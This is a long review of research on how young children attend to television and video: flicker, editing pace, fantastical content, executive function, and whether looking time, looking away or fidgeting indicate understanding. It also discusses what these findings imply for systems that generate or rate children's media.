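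Shepherd reduced every frame to 256 by 256 pixels and separated lightness from colour. Her measure is:

flicker = [Σᵢ Σₚ |Lᵢ(p) − Lᵢ₋₁(p)|] ÷ (n − 1)

Here Lᵢ(p) is the lightness of pixel p in frame i, and n is the number of frames. For each pair of neighbouring frames, the software adds up how much every pixel has brightened or darkened. It then averages those totals over the video.

Ad-supported videos had the most flicker. With year of publication held constant, PBS videos scored 106,341 lower than these, and paid programmes also scored significantly lower. Flicker rose by about 6,234 with each later year of publication.

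The sample included *CoComelon* videos from both YouTube and Netflix, which allowed a comparison within a single brand. Their average flicker was 237,972 on YouTube and 154,371 on Netflix, so the YouTube versions had 54 per cent more. These totals cover 65,536 pixels, so the average change per pixel from one frame to the next was 3.63 units of lightness on YouTube and 2.36 on Netflix. By the same conversion, the gap between PBS and ad-supported videos is 1.62 units per pixel, and the yearly rise is about 0.1.

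Shepherd doesn't specify whether her lightness scale runs to 100 or 255, so the YouTube figure could be about 3.6 or 1.4 per cent of the full range, respectively. Either way, most pixels change very little from frame to frame most of the time.

An average like this also doesn't show where the flicker comes from. In a quiet conversation at 25 frames a second, each pixel might change by 1 unit per frame, except at a cut every two seconds, when it changes by 50. The average is (49 × 1 + 50) ÷ 50, or 1.98. An unbroken shot of a dancing crowd, with a steady change of 2 units per frame, would score almost the same. The measure also leaves out sound, which matters so much at the start of a look. And it depends on the frame rate, because a higher rate divides the same smooth movement into smaller steps. Shepherd matched the frame rates of her videos, and anyone using flicker to limit a generator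 would have to do the same.

Shepherd did not show these videos to children or measure what they learned from them. Her conclusion that free videos are more likely to disrupt learning relies on other experiments, including her own with different materials. Her argument that poorer children are harmed more relies on survey evidence that they watch more YouTube. Both claims could be right, but the *CoComelon* figures alone show only that the YouTube versions flickered more.

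### Self-control after a fast programme

A common worry is that fast programmes leave children unable to concentrate or control themselves afterwards. Researchers test this with tasks that measure executive function, the mental skills people use to pursue a goal, such as keeping information in mind, resisting an impulse and switching to a new rule. The theory is that rapid changes keep forcing a child to reorient, which tires the skills she needs for the next task.

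In an early test, Anderson, Levin and Lorch (1977) divided 72 four-year-olds into three groups. One watched a 40-minute programme spliced together from fast segments of *Sesame Street*, one watched a 40-minute programme made from slow segments, and one listened to a parent reading. Afterwards the groups did not differ in impulsiveness, persistence with a puzzle or how they played. In their review *Television and Children's Executive Function*, Lillard, Li and Boguszewski (2015) warn that the fast version was not fast by today's standards. The rate of cuts in *Sesame Street* doubled between 1980 and 2000, and even then the show was among the slowest children's programmes.

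Cooper, Uller, Pettifer and Stolc (2009) edited a film of an adult reading a story into a fast version with many cuts and a slow version with few, keeping the content the same. The 37 children, aged four to seven, watched for three and a half minutes and then took a computer test of attention. Those who saw the fast version made fewer errors overall. Four-year-olds shifted their attention better after the slow version, but six-year-olds did so after the fast one. The study had few children at each age, so this reversal needs to be confirmed in a larger one.

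Lillard and Peterson (2011), whose experiment made the worry famous, randomly assigned 60 four-year-olds to nine minutes of *SpongeBob SquarePants*, *Caillou* (a gentle cartoon about a small boy) or drawing. *SpongeBob* changed scene about three times as often as *Caillou*. The children then repeated numbers backwards, moved puzzle pieces according to rules, played a game in which they had to do the opposite of what they heard, and tried to wait for a larger snack. The *SpongeBob* group did worse than both other groups. The researchers had not tested the children beforehand, but the groups were similar in their parents' ratings of attention problems and in how much television they watched.

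*SpongeBob* is also full of impossible events, and *Caillou* has none. Lillard's team therefore tried to separate pace from fantasy, by which they meant events that break the laws of physics, not talking animals or cartoons in general. They tested 80 four-year-olds before and after one of four programmes:

| | Realistic | Fantastical |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | *Little Bill* | *Little Einsteins* |
| Fast | *Phineas and Ferb*, without its talking platypus | *SpongeBob SquarePants* |

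Children did worse after the fantastical programmes, and pace made no significant difference. They did as badly after the slow *Little Einsteins* as after the fast *SpongeBob*. In a separate experiment with 60 four-year-olds, children also scored lower after *Martha Speaks*, a fast and fantastical programme intended to teach vocabulary, than after a book, and they didn't learn the words from either.

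But each box in the table contains only one programme, so any other difference between the programmes could be responsible for the results. Lillard and colleagues acknowledge that some of the stories may have been easier to understand than others. Rhodes and colleagues later found a similar effect in 80 children aged five and six, but they used *Little Bill* and *Little Einsteins* again, so the same problem remains. Fan and colleagues provide more useful support. They tested 218 children aged four to seven with mostly different cartoons and also found an effect of fantasy but not of pace. *The immediate impacts of TV programs on preschoolers' executive functions and attention* (Namazi and Sadeghi, 2024) describes both later studies.

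Kostyrka-Allchorne and colleagues made their own videos instead, which gave them more control. In 2017 they showed 70 children aged two to four and a half a four-minute story with either fast or slow editing. Children switched between toys more often after the fast version. In 2019 they tested 187 children aged three and a half to five, varying both the pace of the story and whether it was fantastical or realistic. Pace did not affect the children's ability to hold back a response. Fantasy improved it, which was the opposite of Lillard's result. Fast editing led to quicker responses on an attention test, but only when the story was realistic. The films lasted only about five minutes, which may not have been long enough to tire the children.

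Essex and colleagues (2022) found that the programmes that had lowered children's scores in research by Lillard's team also had more flicker and more densely detailed pictures. Salience is therefore another possible explanation for the apparent effect of fantasy.

Essex, Bedford and colleagues (2025), in *Toddlers Viewing Fantastical Cartoons*, tested this with old *Looney Tunes* clips. They paired each clip showing an impossible event, such as Daffy Duck multiplying to perform a dance, with a clip from the same episode that had no such event. Thirty-six 18-month-olds watched each set for about seven minutes, on visits about a week apart. Between viewings, a black circle flashed on one side of a screen, followed a second later by a cartoon animal on the other side. To do well, a toddler had to learn to ignore the circle and look to where the animal would appear.

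After the realistic clips, the toddlers' rate of correct anticipation rose by 45 percentage points from the start of the session to the end, compared with 28 points after the fantastical clips. Essex and colleagues found no difference between the two kinds of clip in the eye movements they used to measure automatic attention, so they suspect that impossible events take a lot of effort to understand.

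This is the best attempt so far to separate fantasy from salience, but it isn't decisive. The difference between conditions appeared only in the last block of trials, when about 25 toddlers were left in each. The fantastical clips also had 23 per cent more flicker on average and five more cuts in total. Neither of these differences was statistically significant, but with only eight pairs of clips, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

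The newest meta-analysis, by Hinten, Scarf and Imuta, combined 19 studies of pace (1,431 children) and 16 studies of fantasy (1,297 children). Dolan (2025) reports in *Fantastical content, not editing speed, depletes children's cognitive resources* that pace had no significant overall effect, but children scored lower after fantastical programmes than after realistic ones. Hinten told Dolan that the difference was "not especially large" and that results varied greatly between studies. In the studies of pace, results were worse for attention and impulse control than for planning and problem-solving, so fast editing may still have a narrow effect that doesn't show in the overall average.

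The evidence therefore does not show that fast cutting generally damages self-control, even for an hour, or that any speed is safe. Most of the experiments used 4 to 40 minutes of ordinary television, and generative media could cut faster than any of those programmes and run for longer.

### Claims of lasting harm

These experiments tested children within minutes of viewing. Lillard and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how long the effect lasts, and Hinten and colleagues think it is short. A child who struggles to follow instructions just after a cartoon has not necessarily suffered lasting harm.

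The best-known claim of lasting harm comes from Christakis and colleagues (2004), who used a long-running American survey. Mothers of about 1,300 children reported their child's television viewing at ages one and three and behaviour at seven. For each extra hour of daily viewing at either early age, the odds of attention problems at seven were 9 per cent higher. About one child in ten had such problems, so an extra hour would correspond to a rise from 10 per cent to just under 11. The survey did not record what the children watched, so it cannot show whether cuts, pace or sound contributed to the association.

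Foster and Watkins (2010) reanalysed the same survey without assuming that every additional hour mattered equally. They found a link only at very high levels of viewing, and it disappeared when they adjusted for two more facts about the families. McBee, Brand and Dixon (2021) ran 848 versions of the analysis, varying which children to include, what to adjust for and how to define an attention problem. Only about a fifth produced a statistically significant link, and most of those depended on choices they considered questionable. The survey is therefore weak evidence that early television causes attention problems.

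Later studies have not settled the question. *Associations Between Early Screen Exposure and Neurocognitive Outcomes in Children*, a 2026 review of children aged two to five, found that those with more screen exposure commonly had poorer attention and executive function. But *Exposure to interactive media, but at low levels*, a meta-analysis of 30 studies and 7,740 children under seven, found no significant overall relationship between media exposure and executive function. Even a consistent link would not show that screens cause poorer attention, because parents may turn to screens more often when a child is already restless.

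Experiments on mice avoid that problem but are hard to apply to children. In 2012 Christakis and colleagues exposed young mice to cartoon soundtracks and changing coloured lights for six hours a day over 42 days. The mice later became hyperactive, did worse on cognitive tests and were less cautious than normal. They had no story to follow, and six hours is a large part of a young mouse's day.

In *Paying attention*, Smith, Bedford and colleagues followed children from 12 months to three and a half years, comparing those who used touchscreens for more than ten minutes a day at the start with those who used them less. Heavy users reacted faster to striking things and showed some signs of weaker voluntary control. But early use did not predict later attention, which suggests that any short-term effects may fade. In 2022 the same team began a randomized trial with 105 families, in which some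 parents removed screens from the hour before bed for seven weeks. The trial can test the effect of bedtime screens, but not of fast editing or loud sounds. To isolate those effects, researchers would have to control what young children watch for months or years. Lillard and colleagues doubt that many parents would even let their child be randomly assigned to watch television or not.

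## Checking when looking goes with understanding

Children who look at a programme more than their classmates usually understand more of it. But when researchers made children look more, by changing the room or the picture, they did not find that the children understood more. The correlation may therefore be a poor reason to reward looking.

### Taking the toys away

Lorch, Anderson and Levin (1979), in *The relationship of visual attention to children's comprehension of television*, showed a 40-minute version of *Sesame Street* to 72 five-year-olds, half of whom had toys to play with. Hartman (1980), in *The interrelationship between visual and auditory attention and children's comprehension of television*, reports that the children without toys looked at the screen 87 per cent of the time and those with toys 44 per cent, a difference of about 17 minutes. When the researchers tested the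 children afterwards, the two groups had understood the programme equally well.

Within each group, however, children who looked more also understood more. This held even for questions about things the programme conveyed only in sound.

Both results make sense if children look because they understand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the programme has ten segments of equal length and a child's language and knowledge determine how many she can follow. With toys in the room, she looks during 70 per cent of a segment she can follow, which is enough to understand it, and 10 per cent of one she can't. Without toys she has little else to do, so the figures rise to 95 and 75 per cent.

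| | Segments understood | Looking with toys | Looking without toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child A | 7 | 52% | 89% |
| Child B | 4 | 34% | 83% |
| Average | 5.5 | 43% | 86% |

Whether or not the room has toys, children who look more understand more. Taking the toys away doubles children's average looking time but doesn't improve their understanding. They spend some of the extra time looking at segments they would have understood anyway, and the rest looking at segments they can't follow however long they look.

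The example also shows that looking is a better clue to which of the two children is following the story when toys are available. Their looking differs by 18 percentage points with toys, but by only 6 without them. A child strapped into a car seat with a tablet is more like the children without toys.

Children with better language may both enjoy *Sesame Street* more and answer more questions about it, which could explain the correlation between looking and understanding. With 36 children in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the extra looking. It also doesn't show that children can understand the program without the picture, because even those with toys looked at the screen for almost 18 minutes.

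Hartman repeated the test with 60 five-year-olds and a 20-minute *Sesame Street* tape, and added a group who had a record playing in the room. Children with neither toys nor a record looked nearly twice as much as those with toys, and again they understood no more. Looking was clearly related to comprehension only for segments that presented their main information in pictures, and the relationship was weak for segments that relied on sound. Extra looking didn't improve comprehension in either study, but the results differ on whether a child who is looking is also listening better.

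### Making the programme senseless

If understanding keeps children looking, they should look less when a programme stops making sense. In the 1981 experiment with shuffled shots and altered speech, they did so at all three ages tested (two, three and a half, and five). The Association for Psychological Science reports that a muddled sequence upset some children so much that they went up to the screen and tried to fix it.

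In the button-pressing experiment in *Preschool children's attention to television* (Lorch and Castle, 1997), 35 five-year-olds watched a *Sesame Street* programme in which some segments were normal, some had their scenes in the wrong order and some had incomprehensible speech. A slow response to the signal suggests that the programme is taking up more of a child's mental capacity.

The children responded more slowly when the speech made sense, but only while they were looking at the screen. When they were looking away, they responded at the same speed to every kind of segment, which suggests they weren't following the speech closely. Children playing with toys probably listen just enough to notice when to look back. That would help explain how the children with toys in the 1979 experiment kept up with the programme.

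The slowing during long looks occurred only in normal segments. Children can look for a long time at something they don't understand, but apparently it doesn't occupy them in the same way. A camera that records only how long they look would not detect the difference.

### When babies begin to notice

Pempek, Kirkorian and colleagues (2010), in *Video Comprehensibility and Attention in Very Young Children*, tried to find the age at which children first respond to whether a video makes sense. They showed 103 children aged 6, 12, 18 and 24 months a ten-minute segment of *Teletubbies*, a series for infants and toddlers, and a distorted version of it. The distorted version had either its shots in random order or each line of speech reversed, but kept the cuts and sound effects. Each child sat on a parent's lap with toys in reach.

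Half of the children saw the normal version first and half saw the distorted one first. These are the results for whichever version came first:

| Age | Average look, normal | Average look, distorted | Time looking, normal | Time looking, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9.2 seconds | 8.9 seconds | 58% | 56% |
| 12 months | 8.2 seconds | 8.0 seconds | 48% | 50% |
| 18 months | 14.6 seconds | 8.4 seconds | 64% | 65% |
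| 24 months | 23.1 seconds | 9.5 seconds | 79% | 64% |

At 6 and 12 months, the programme's comprehensibility made almost no difference. At 18 and 24 months, children's individual looks were significantly longer when the programme was comprehensible. Total looking time did not differ significantly at any age, although the gap at 24 months is wide enough that a study with more than 13 children per group might have confirmed it.

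The 18-month-olds looked at both versions for about the same total time, but their looks at the distorted one were shorter. Dividing total looking time by average look length gives about 26 looks at the normal version in ten minutes and 46 at the distorted one. A device that timed each look would therefore have detected that something was wrong with the distorted version, while one that only added up seconds would not.

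Look length worked as a sign of understanding here because Pempek and colleagues kept the formal features almost unchanged. If a generator adds flashes while changing the story, a longer look could come from the flashes. Look length is therefore useful for comparing two versions with the same cuts, movement and sound effects, but much less useful for comparing a calm programme with a frantic one.

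Heart rate would not solve the problem. The children's hearts slowed further during long looks, as in earlier research, but by a similar amount whether or not the programme made sense. A wristband could perhaps detect that a toddler was absorbed, but not whether what she was watching made sense.

In the second ten minutes, children who had started with the distorted version gave the normal one only short looks, even at 18 and 24 months. Pempek and colleagues suspect that these children had decided *Teletubbies* made no sense and stopped giving it sustained attention. Tiredness is another possibility, because looking fell by about a fifth at every age. Either way, a system that rates each video by the looks it receives could underrate a good video because a bad one came before it.

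### Where children look on the screen

An eye tracker can record whether a child is looking at the picture and which part she is looking at. Adults following the same story tend to look at the same place at the same time. Kirkorian and Anderson (2018), in *Effect of sequential video shot comprehensibility on attentional synchrony*, tested whether four-year-olds do too.

Researchers showed 30 four-year-olds and 32 adults ten segments of *Sesame Street*, with the shots in each segment either in their normal order or shuffled. For every frame, the researchers fitted an ellipse around the places where the viewers in each group were looking. The smaller the ellipse, the more closely the viewers agreed on where to look.

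At the start of a shot, the ellipse measuring the spread of the adults' gaze had an estimated area of about 34 on the researchers' scale when the shots were in order and 42 when they were shuffled. The children's gaze was more scattered, with an area of about 68 whether or not the shots were shuffled.

The children's gaze did reflect the story slightly. In the normal version, viewers within each group agreed more closely on where to look as a segment went on, with the adults' ellipse shrinking about three times as fast as the children's. In the shuffled version, neither group's agreement changed. Kirkorian and Anderson interpret the growing agreement as a sign of shared understanding, but they did not ask viewers about the segments. The measure also needs a group of viewers, so it can't show whether a particular child is following the story.

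Gaze data would also be difficult to collect at home. Even in the laboratory, less than half of the possible data from the four-year-olds was usable, compared with more than 80 per cent for the adults. With a tablet propped on a sofa, the usable share would probably be lower.

Knowing that a child is looking at the most striking part of the picture isn't much help either. Jing (2021), in *Young Children's Information Processing of Digital Media Content*, found that visual salience predicted adults' eye movements during *Sesame Street* better than it predicted four-year-olds'. A less comprehensible version made the adults' gaze follow salience more closely but had little effect on the children's. Salience may predict adults' gaze better because film-makers often make the most important thing in a shot the most striking one, and adults find it faster.

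### Watching the same episode again

Young children like to watch the same video many times. In a 1997 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, parents said that 69 per cent of children aged two to four "almost always" watched videos repeatedly. Repeat viewing is useful to researchers because a child's understanding can grow from one viewing to the next while the cuts and sounds stay the same.

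Crawley and colleagues (1999) showed children aged three to five an episode of *Blue's Clues*, a preschool series in which a man asks viewers to help him solve puzzles set by his animated puppy. Some children watched the episode once, and others watched it once a day for five days. Those who watched repeatedly joined in more as the days went by, especially during the educational parts, and understood the episode better than those who saw it once.

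Their looking hardly reflected this progress. Among the 36 children who watched five times, three- and four-year-olds looked about as much on the fifth day as on the first, while five-year-olds looked less. These results come from *The effects of repeated viewing on preschool children's attention to television*, a thesis from the same project (Crawley-Davis, 1998).

A system rewarded for looking would therefore have measured no benefit from showing a three-year-old the episode again. With a five-year-old it would have measured a decline, even though she was probably looking less because she now knew the episode well. How much the children joined in was a more informative signal, at least for a programme that asks questions and waits for answers.

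Crawley-Davis used the results to compare theories of attention. If children look mainly because features are new, looking should fall with repetition at every age. If they look mainly in order to understand, three-year-olds should look more as the episode becomes clearer, four-year-olds should look more and then less, and five-year-olds should look less from the start. Only the five-year-olds matched the second theory's predictions. The younger children's looking stayed steady, which fits neither theory well. But with only 11 to 13 children of each age, she could easily have missed a modest rise or fall.

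She also compared the mainly educational parts of the episode with the parts that were mainly entertainment. Children looked more at the educational parts during the first three viewings, but the difference had disappeared by the fourth. In this programme, at least, the producers could teach children and hold their attention at the same time.

Enjoyment may also be a poor guide to what children gain from repetition. In an experiment by Mares that Crawley-Davis describes, children watched a short story whose main character was either pretty but unkind or ugly but generous. Among children who saw it once, the younger ones understood it less well than the older ones, but there was no such gap among children who saw it four times. Yet those who saw it only once said they enjoyed it more than those who saw it four times. A service that asked children to rate each video might stop showing a story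 just as the youngest were beginning to understand it.

### Striking features that help and ones that compete

Striking features can improve understanding when they come at the right moment. Calvert and colleagues (1982) showed a cartoon to kindergartners and older primary-school children and then tested their understanding. The children, particularly the younger ones, understood important parts of the plot better when striking sights or sounds accompanied those parts.

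In the story about the lost dog, a bark just as he appears behind the shed could make a child look up from her toys in time to see him. The same bark ten seconds later might make her look up at an empty garden. A system that counts looks would reward both barks similarly. The invented model in which any added salience reduces understanding therefore underestimates effects that draw attention to the story.

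Shepherd and Kidd (2024), in *Visual engagement is not synonymous with learning in young children*, tested the opposite case, in which the striking features had nothing to do with the lesson. They taught children aged three to six made-up names for six toy monsters. A picture of each monster appeared on a screen twice while a voice named it, so each child heard each name four times. The background was plain grey for 26 children and a silent, colourful video of a natural scene for the other 23, with a different scene every time. The researchers assigned the children to groups at random, and parents wore blindfolds or closed their eyes so they could not influence their children.

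After the lesson, the children took two tests. In the implicit test, two monsters appeared on the screen and a voice asked the child to find one. The researchers counted the answer as correct if the child looked longer at the monster the voice had named, which would happen about half the time by chance. In the explicit test, all six toys were on a table and the experimenter asked the child to hand over each one by name. A child who guessed would be right about one time in six.

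| | Grey background | Moving background |
|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the screen during the lesson | 81.0% | 87.4% |
| Correct in the implicit test | 72.4% | 71.6% |
| Correct in the explicit test | 53% | 47% |

The moving backgrounds clearly made children look more. The children also fidgeted less, according to the fuller version in Shepherd's 2026 dissertation. But they did not learn more names. The implicit scores were almost identical, and the explicit scores differed by about a third of a toy per child, a gap that could easily arise by chance with 49 children (p = 0.44).

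Shepherd and Kidd then examined whether the children who looked longest had learned most. In the explicit test, longer looking went with better scores when the background was grey but worse scores when it was moving. This difference was statistically significant after adjusting for the children's ages (p = 0.0017), but it did not appear in the implicit test.

How long a child looked at the monster itself did not predict her score on either test, whatever the background, so the pattern can't be explained simply by children in the second group spending their extra looking on the scenery. The researchers controlled only the background, and each child decided how long to look, so those who stared longest at the moving scenes may have been the children who find distractions hardest to ignore and would have struggled with the names anyway. The pattern also comes from just 23 children, most of whom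 must have looked nearly all the time for their average to reach 87 per cent.

The paper's discussion claims more than these results support. It begins by stating that drawing more attention with striking features "resulted in worse learning outcomes". Evidence that the moving backgrounds caused worse learning would be a difference between the two randomly assigned groups, but they did not differ significantly. Later in the same discussion, Shepherd and Kidd write that children in both conditions "performed at the same level". The dissertation keeps the stronger claim. It also suggests that the children who looked most were overstimulated, but the experiment did not measure overstimulation directly.

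The more modest finding is still useful to someone choosing a reward. The moving backgrounds increased looking by more than six percentage points without any detectable gain in learning, much as removing the toys had in 1979. A system rewarded for children's looking would have kept the backgrounds. A larger experiment could show whether they also harmed learning. Shepherd and Kidd point out that their quiet natural scenes were probably less stimulating than much of what children watch online, so commercial videos might have a larger effect.

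### What looking can indicate at each age

**Under 18 months.** Looking shows that something on or around the screen has attracted a baby, but it is almost no evidence that she is following the programme. How much she looks may also depend heavily on the adult beside her. In a study by Barr and colleagues (2008, described by Pempek and colleagues), children aged 12 to 18 months watched videos at home with a parent. Those whose parents did little to help them engage with the video looked 47 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those whose parents helped most. A system that recorded the higher figure could easily attribute it to the video rather than to the parent's help.

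**From 18 months to 3 years**, longer looks begin to be evidence that a programme makes sense to children, provided the versions being compared have the same formal features. A producer who wants to know whether toddlers can follow the lost-dog story could show one group the normal version and another group the same shots in random order. If looks are equally short in both groups, the toddlers probably aren't following the story. If looks are longer for the normal version, the toddlers have noticed that its shots follow from one another. They may still not know where the dog went, so the producer would have to ask them to point to his hiding place. The comparison needs groups of children because a single toddler's looks vary too much with mood and with what the child has just watched.

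**From 3 to 6 years.** When a child has something else to do, how much she looks is a reasonable but weak clue to whether she is following. Looking half the time need not be a concern, since the five-year-olds with toys looked about that much and understood as much as those who hardly looked away. A drop in looking is harder to interpret, because a programme can be too easy as well as too hard. A five-year-old who turns away from the lost dog may be confused, or she may have worked out several minutes ago that he is behind the shed. At this age, a system can ask her which it is.

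## Reading looking away and fidgeting

A baby can't explain why she stopped watching, but researchers can compare the moment she looked away with what was happening on the screen. Babies look away at fairly systematic points, which depend partly on how much they still have to learn from what they're watching.

### Too predictable or too surprising

In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 42 infants aged 7 and 8 months a series of animated boxes. Each box opened and closed every two seconds, revealing either a toy or nothing. Some boxes nearly always held the toy, some rarely did, and others were in between. The sequence ended when the infant looked away for a full second.

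To measure how surprising each event was, the researchers used a model learner that simply counts what it has seen:

probability of an event = (times it has happened + 1) ÷ (events so far + 2)

surprise = −log₂(probability)

If the toy has appeared four times in a row, the model gives it a 5 in 6 chance of appearing again. Another appearance would carry 0.26 bits of surprise, while an empty box would carry 2.58 bits. If the toy has appeared three times and been missing twice, an empty box has a 3 in 7 chance and would carry 1.22 bits of surprise. Infants were least likely to look away when surprise was around 1.25 bits, and more likely to do so when it was much lower or much higher.

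The effect was small and barely statistically significant. Each one-unit rise in squared surprise, a measure of how far an event was from the average, increased the chance of looking away by 5 per cent. In a second experiment, with 30 infants and three boxes on the screen, the increase was 43 per cent in a model that also included which toy had appeared just before.

The pattern also appears with sounds and in older children. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin, in *The Goldilocks Effect in Infant Auditory Attention*, found it with sounds in babies of the same age. Cubit, Canale and colleagues, in *Visual Attention Preference for Intermediate Predictability in Young Children*, found it in 72 children aged three to six, who watched unfamiliar objects pop out of four windows. The effect was again small, about 6 per cent, and did not differ detectably between the younger and older halves of the group.

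### Looking while there is something to learn

Surprise is an imperfect guide to what a child can learn. Television static is unpredictable from one moment to the next, but nobody learns to predict it by watching more. Information gain avoids this problem by measuring how much an event changes what a learner should expect next.

Poli, Serino and colleagues compared the two measures in eight-month-olds in *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning* (2020). A shape appeared in the middle of the screen and then in one of four surrounding locations. Each sequence had one most likely location, where the shape appeared 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the time, and infants could learn which one it was. The sequence stopped if the infant looked away for one second.

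The calculation starts with four equally likely locations, at 25 per cent each. If the shape appears at the top left, the counting model raises that location to (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 4), or 40 per cent, and lowers the others to 20 per cent each. Information gain compares the new probabilities with the old ones:

information gain = Σ new × log₂(new ÷ old)

= 0.4 × log₂(0.4 ÷ 0.25) + 3 × 0.2 × log₂(0.2 ÷ 0.25)

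= 0.271 − 0.193 = 0.078 bits

The same formulas show how surprise and information gain come apart later in a sequence:

| Event | Surprise (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First appearance, top left | 2.00 | 0.078 |
| Second appearance, top left again | 1.32 | 0.029 |
| Top left again, after ten in a row there | 0.35 | 0.001 |
| A different location, after ten in a row at top left | 3.81 | 0.034 |

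The last event is nearly twice as surprising as the first but less than half as informative. By this formula, a late surprise like this still teaches an infant a little, because the shape might have begun to move around. The Donders Institute's explainer on the study, *How Infants are master learners*, however, states that it teaches nothing new.

De Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025) report in *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* that information gain predicted infants' looking better than surprise or overall predictability did. The infants kept watching a sequence while they could still learn from it and tended to look away once they couldn't.

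Poli, Ghilardi and colleagues (2023), in *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence*, added 40 infants to the original 50 and had usable data from 73. Infants again looked away less when they gained more information. As the session went on, they also seemed to give less weight to events late in each sequence, as if they had learned that the early ones were the most useful. A baby may stop watching a familiar kind of video sooner because she knows how such videos go.

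The evidence on how long infants looked at each shape is less consistent. In the 2023 analysis, more information was associated with shorter looking times, whereas de Boer and colleagues found the opposite in an overlapping group of infants. The two teams used different statistical models, which may explain the conflict. For now, the finding on looking away is better supported.

Older children can show the same tendency when they choose what to do next. In *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues gave 102 four-year-olds a touchscreen game in which the children guessed where characters were hiding and could switch characters whenever they liked. Their choices depended on how much progress they were making as well as on novelty.

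### Infant looking and later IQ

De Boer and colleagues tested some of the same infants again at three and a half. They compared each child's score on a standard intelligence test with how closely the child's looking time at eight months had followed information gain.

Among 60 children, sensitivity accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in IQ (p = 0.006). That is a lot for a short looking task in infancy, but there are reasons for caution. The researchers had preregistered (committed in advance to) a straight-line model, which showed no significant relationship (p = 0.27). The 22 per cent comes from a more flexible curve that they chose later. They also replaced their planned measure, whether infants looked away, with looking time, and added an outlier rule that removed one child.

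The researchers report making all three changes before the analysis, so there is no sign that they searched for a favourable result. But a flexible curve can fit chance patterns in a small sample. A simpler curve accounted for only 10 per cent, and the relationship appeared only among the most sensitive third of the children, about 20 of them. Most came from well-educated families. A larger study that specified the curve in advance would be a much better test.

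Even if the relationship is real, it concerns how closely a baby's looking follows information, not how much she looks. A flash that kept her watching after she had nothing left to learn would increase her looking time, but her looking would follow information less closely.

### From boxes to stories

Predictability is much harder to score in a story than in these experiments, where the researchers knew every event that could happen and could assume that infants began with no strong expectations. A three-year-old watching the lost-dog story already knows something about dogs, sheds and stories, and a scene that is obvious to her may baffle another child. A language model could estimate how predictable a sentence is, but its estimate would reflect the text it was trained on, not what this child knows.

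The researchers also varied the toys, colours and order at random, so that a striking picture could not explain the results. Programme-makers do the reverse when they pair the most surprising moment with a loud noise. In the laboratory, looking away ended the sequence and the next one brought something new, whereas most videos keep playing when a child looks away.

Familiar stories don't fit the pattern well either. Three- and four-year-olds looked at the same *Blue's Clues* episode about as much on the fifth viewing as on the first, though little of it can have surprised them by then. They may still have been working parts of it out, or they may have enjoyed knowing what came next.

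Cubit and colleagues acknowledge that the effect has only been studied in tightly controlled tasks, and they did not measure whether the children learned anything. The experiments are good evidence that a child may look away because she has learned what she can, but they don't establish a level of surprise that a designer could aim for in a cartoon.

### Looking away to calm down

Babies also look away to manage their own arousal, and newborns have few other ways to withdraw. Much of the evidence comes from the still-face procedure, in which an adult plays with a baby, goes silent and expressionless, then plays again. *Neonates’ responses to repeated exposure to a still face* found that newborns reacted to the second still face much as they had to the first, which suggests that it stressed them and that they did not simply get used to it. The paper cites earlier work in which infants with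 too much or too little stimulation looked away to lower their heart rate, and in which looking away reduced distress.

*A break in parental interaction does not affect the temporal dependency* also treats looking away from a parent as a way of regulating arousal. It found that the still face disrupted the usual pattern in the lengths of infants' looks away, but not in the lengths of their looks at the parent.

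Infants look away often, and usually briefly. In *Gaze Synchrony between Mothers with Mood Disorders and Their Infants*, a study of 68 pairs, infants looked away about three times a minute during play and four times a minute when play resumed after a break. Those rates may not be typical of other families. In *What Do Young Infants Do During Eye-Tracking Experiments?*, infants watching a screen looked away for 1.6 seconds on average and looked at the screen for almost 20 seconds at a time. A system that responded after one second would often interrupt an infant who was about to look back anyway.

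*Endogenous oscillatory rhythms and interactive contingencies jointly influence infant attention* found that caregivers quickly adjusted their behaviour, especially where they looked, when the infant's attention shifted.

None of these studies tested whether babies look away from a video to calm themselves. They seem likely to, since a loud, fast video can also overwhelm them, but a face that suddenly stops responding causes a different kind of stress.

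### Working out why a child looked away

A system has to confirm that a child looked away before interpreting it. In both experiments with boxes, Kidd and colleagues discarded about a fifth of the trials because the eye tracker had lost the infant's eyes and recorded a look away that never happened. Usually the infant's head or arm had blocked the tracker.

If the child really did look away, she may have finished with the scene, lost the thread, or become tired, overexcited or distracted. Other evidence can help to separate these:

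| Possible reason | Evidence that would support it | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | She answers correctly, or has seen the scene many times | Move on or end |
| Lost | She answers wrongly, or watches again when the story is simpler | Explain or simplify |
| Tired | Her looks get shorter whatever is playing | Stop |
| Overexcited | She fusses after a loud or fast part and settles when it is quiet | Pause or slow down |
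| Distracted | Somebody spoke or came in, and she soon looks back | Wait |

This is a reasonable but untested starting point, and a child can be both tired and lost. Tiredness builds up quickly in babies. In the three-box experiment, the chance of looking away rose by about 3 per cent with each new sequence, enough to more than double over 32 sequences.

How soon a child looks away also depends on what else is in the room. *Explaining individual differences in infant visual sensory seeking* describes a theory in which people leave a source of information when getting more from it takes more effort than looking elsewhere. Under this theory, a child would look away from the same scene sooner in a room full of toys, even if she understood it equally well.

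A question is probably the most useful check for a child old enough to answer. Suppose a five-year-old is equally likely to be finished or lost, and the system shows her three pictures and asks where the dog is. If children who have finished answer correctly 90 per cent of the time and lost children guess, a correct answer raises the chance that she has finished from 50 to 73 per cent. A second correct answer to a different question raises it to 88 per cent. With a baby, the system would have to rely on what happens after a pause or a change of scene, and a single trial would prove little.

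### Stillness

In the experiment with toy monsters, Shepherd also had two people who didn't know which background each child had seen rate how much the children fidgeted. On a scale from 1 (hardly any movement) to 5 (frequent or pronounced movement), children who saw moving backgrounds averaged 2.85 and those who saw plain grey averaged 3.70 (p = 0.03). One sentence in the dissertation's next chapter gives the opposite result, apparently by mistake.

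Fidgeting did not predict how many names the children learned in either group. The study had usable videos of only 43 children, so it could have missed a modest relationship in either direction. Still, the group that saw moving backgrounds, which had also looked at the screen more, would have seemed more attentive.

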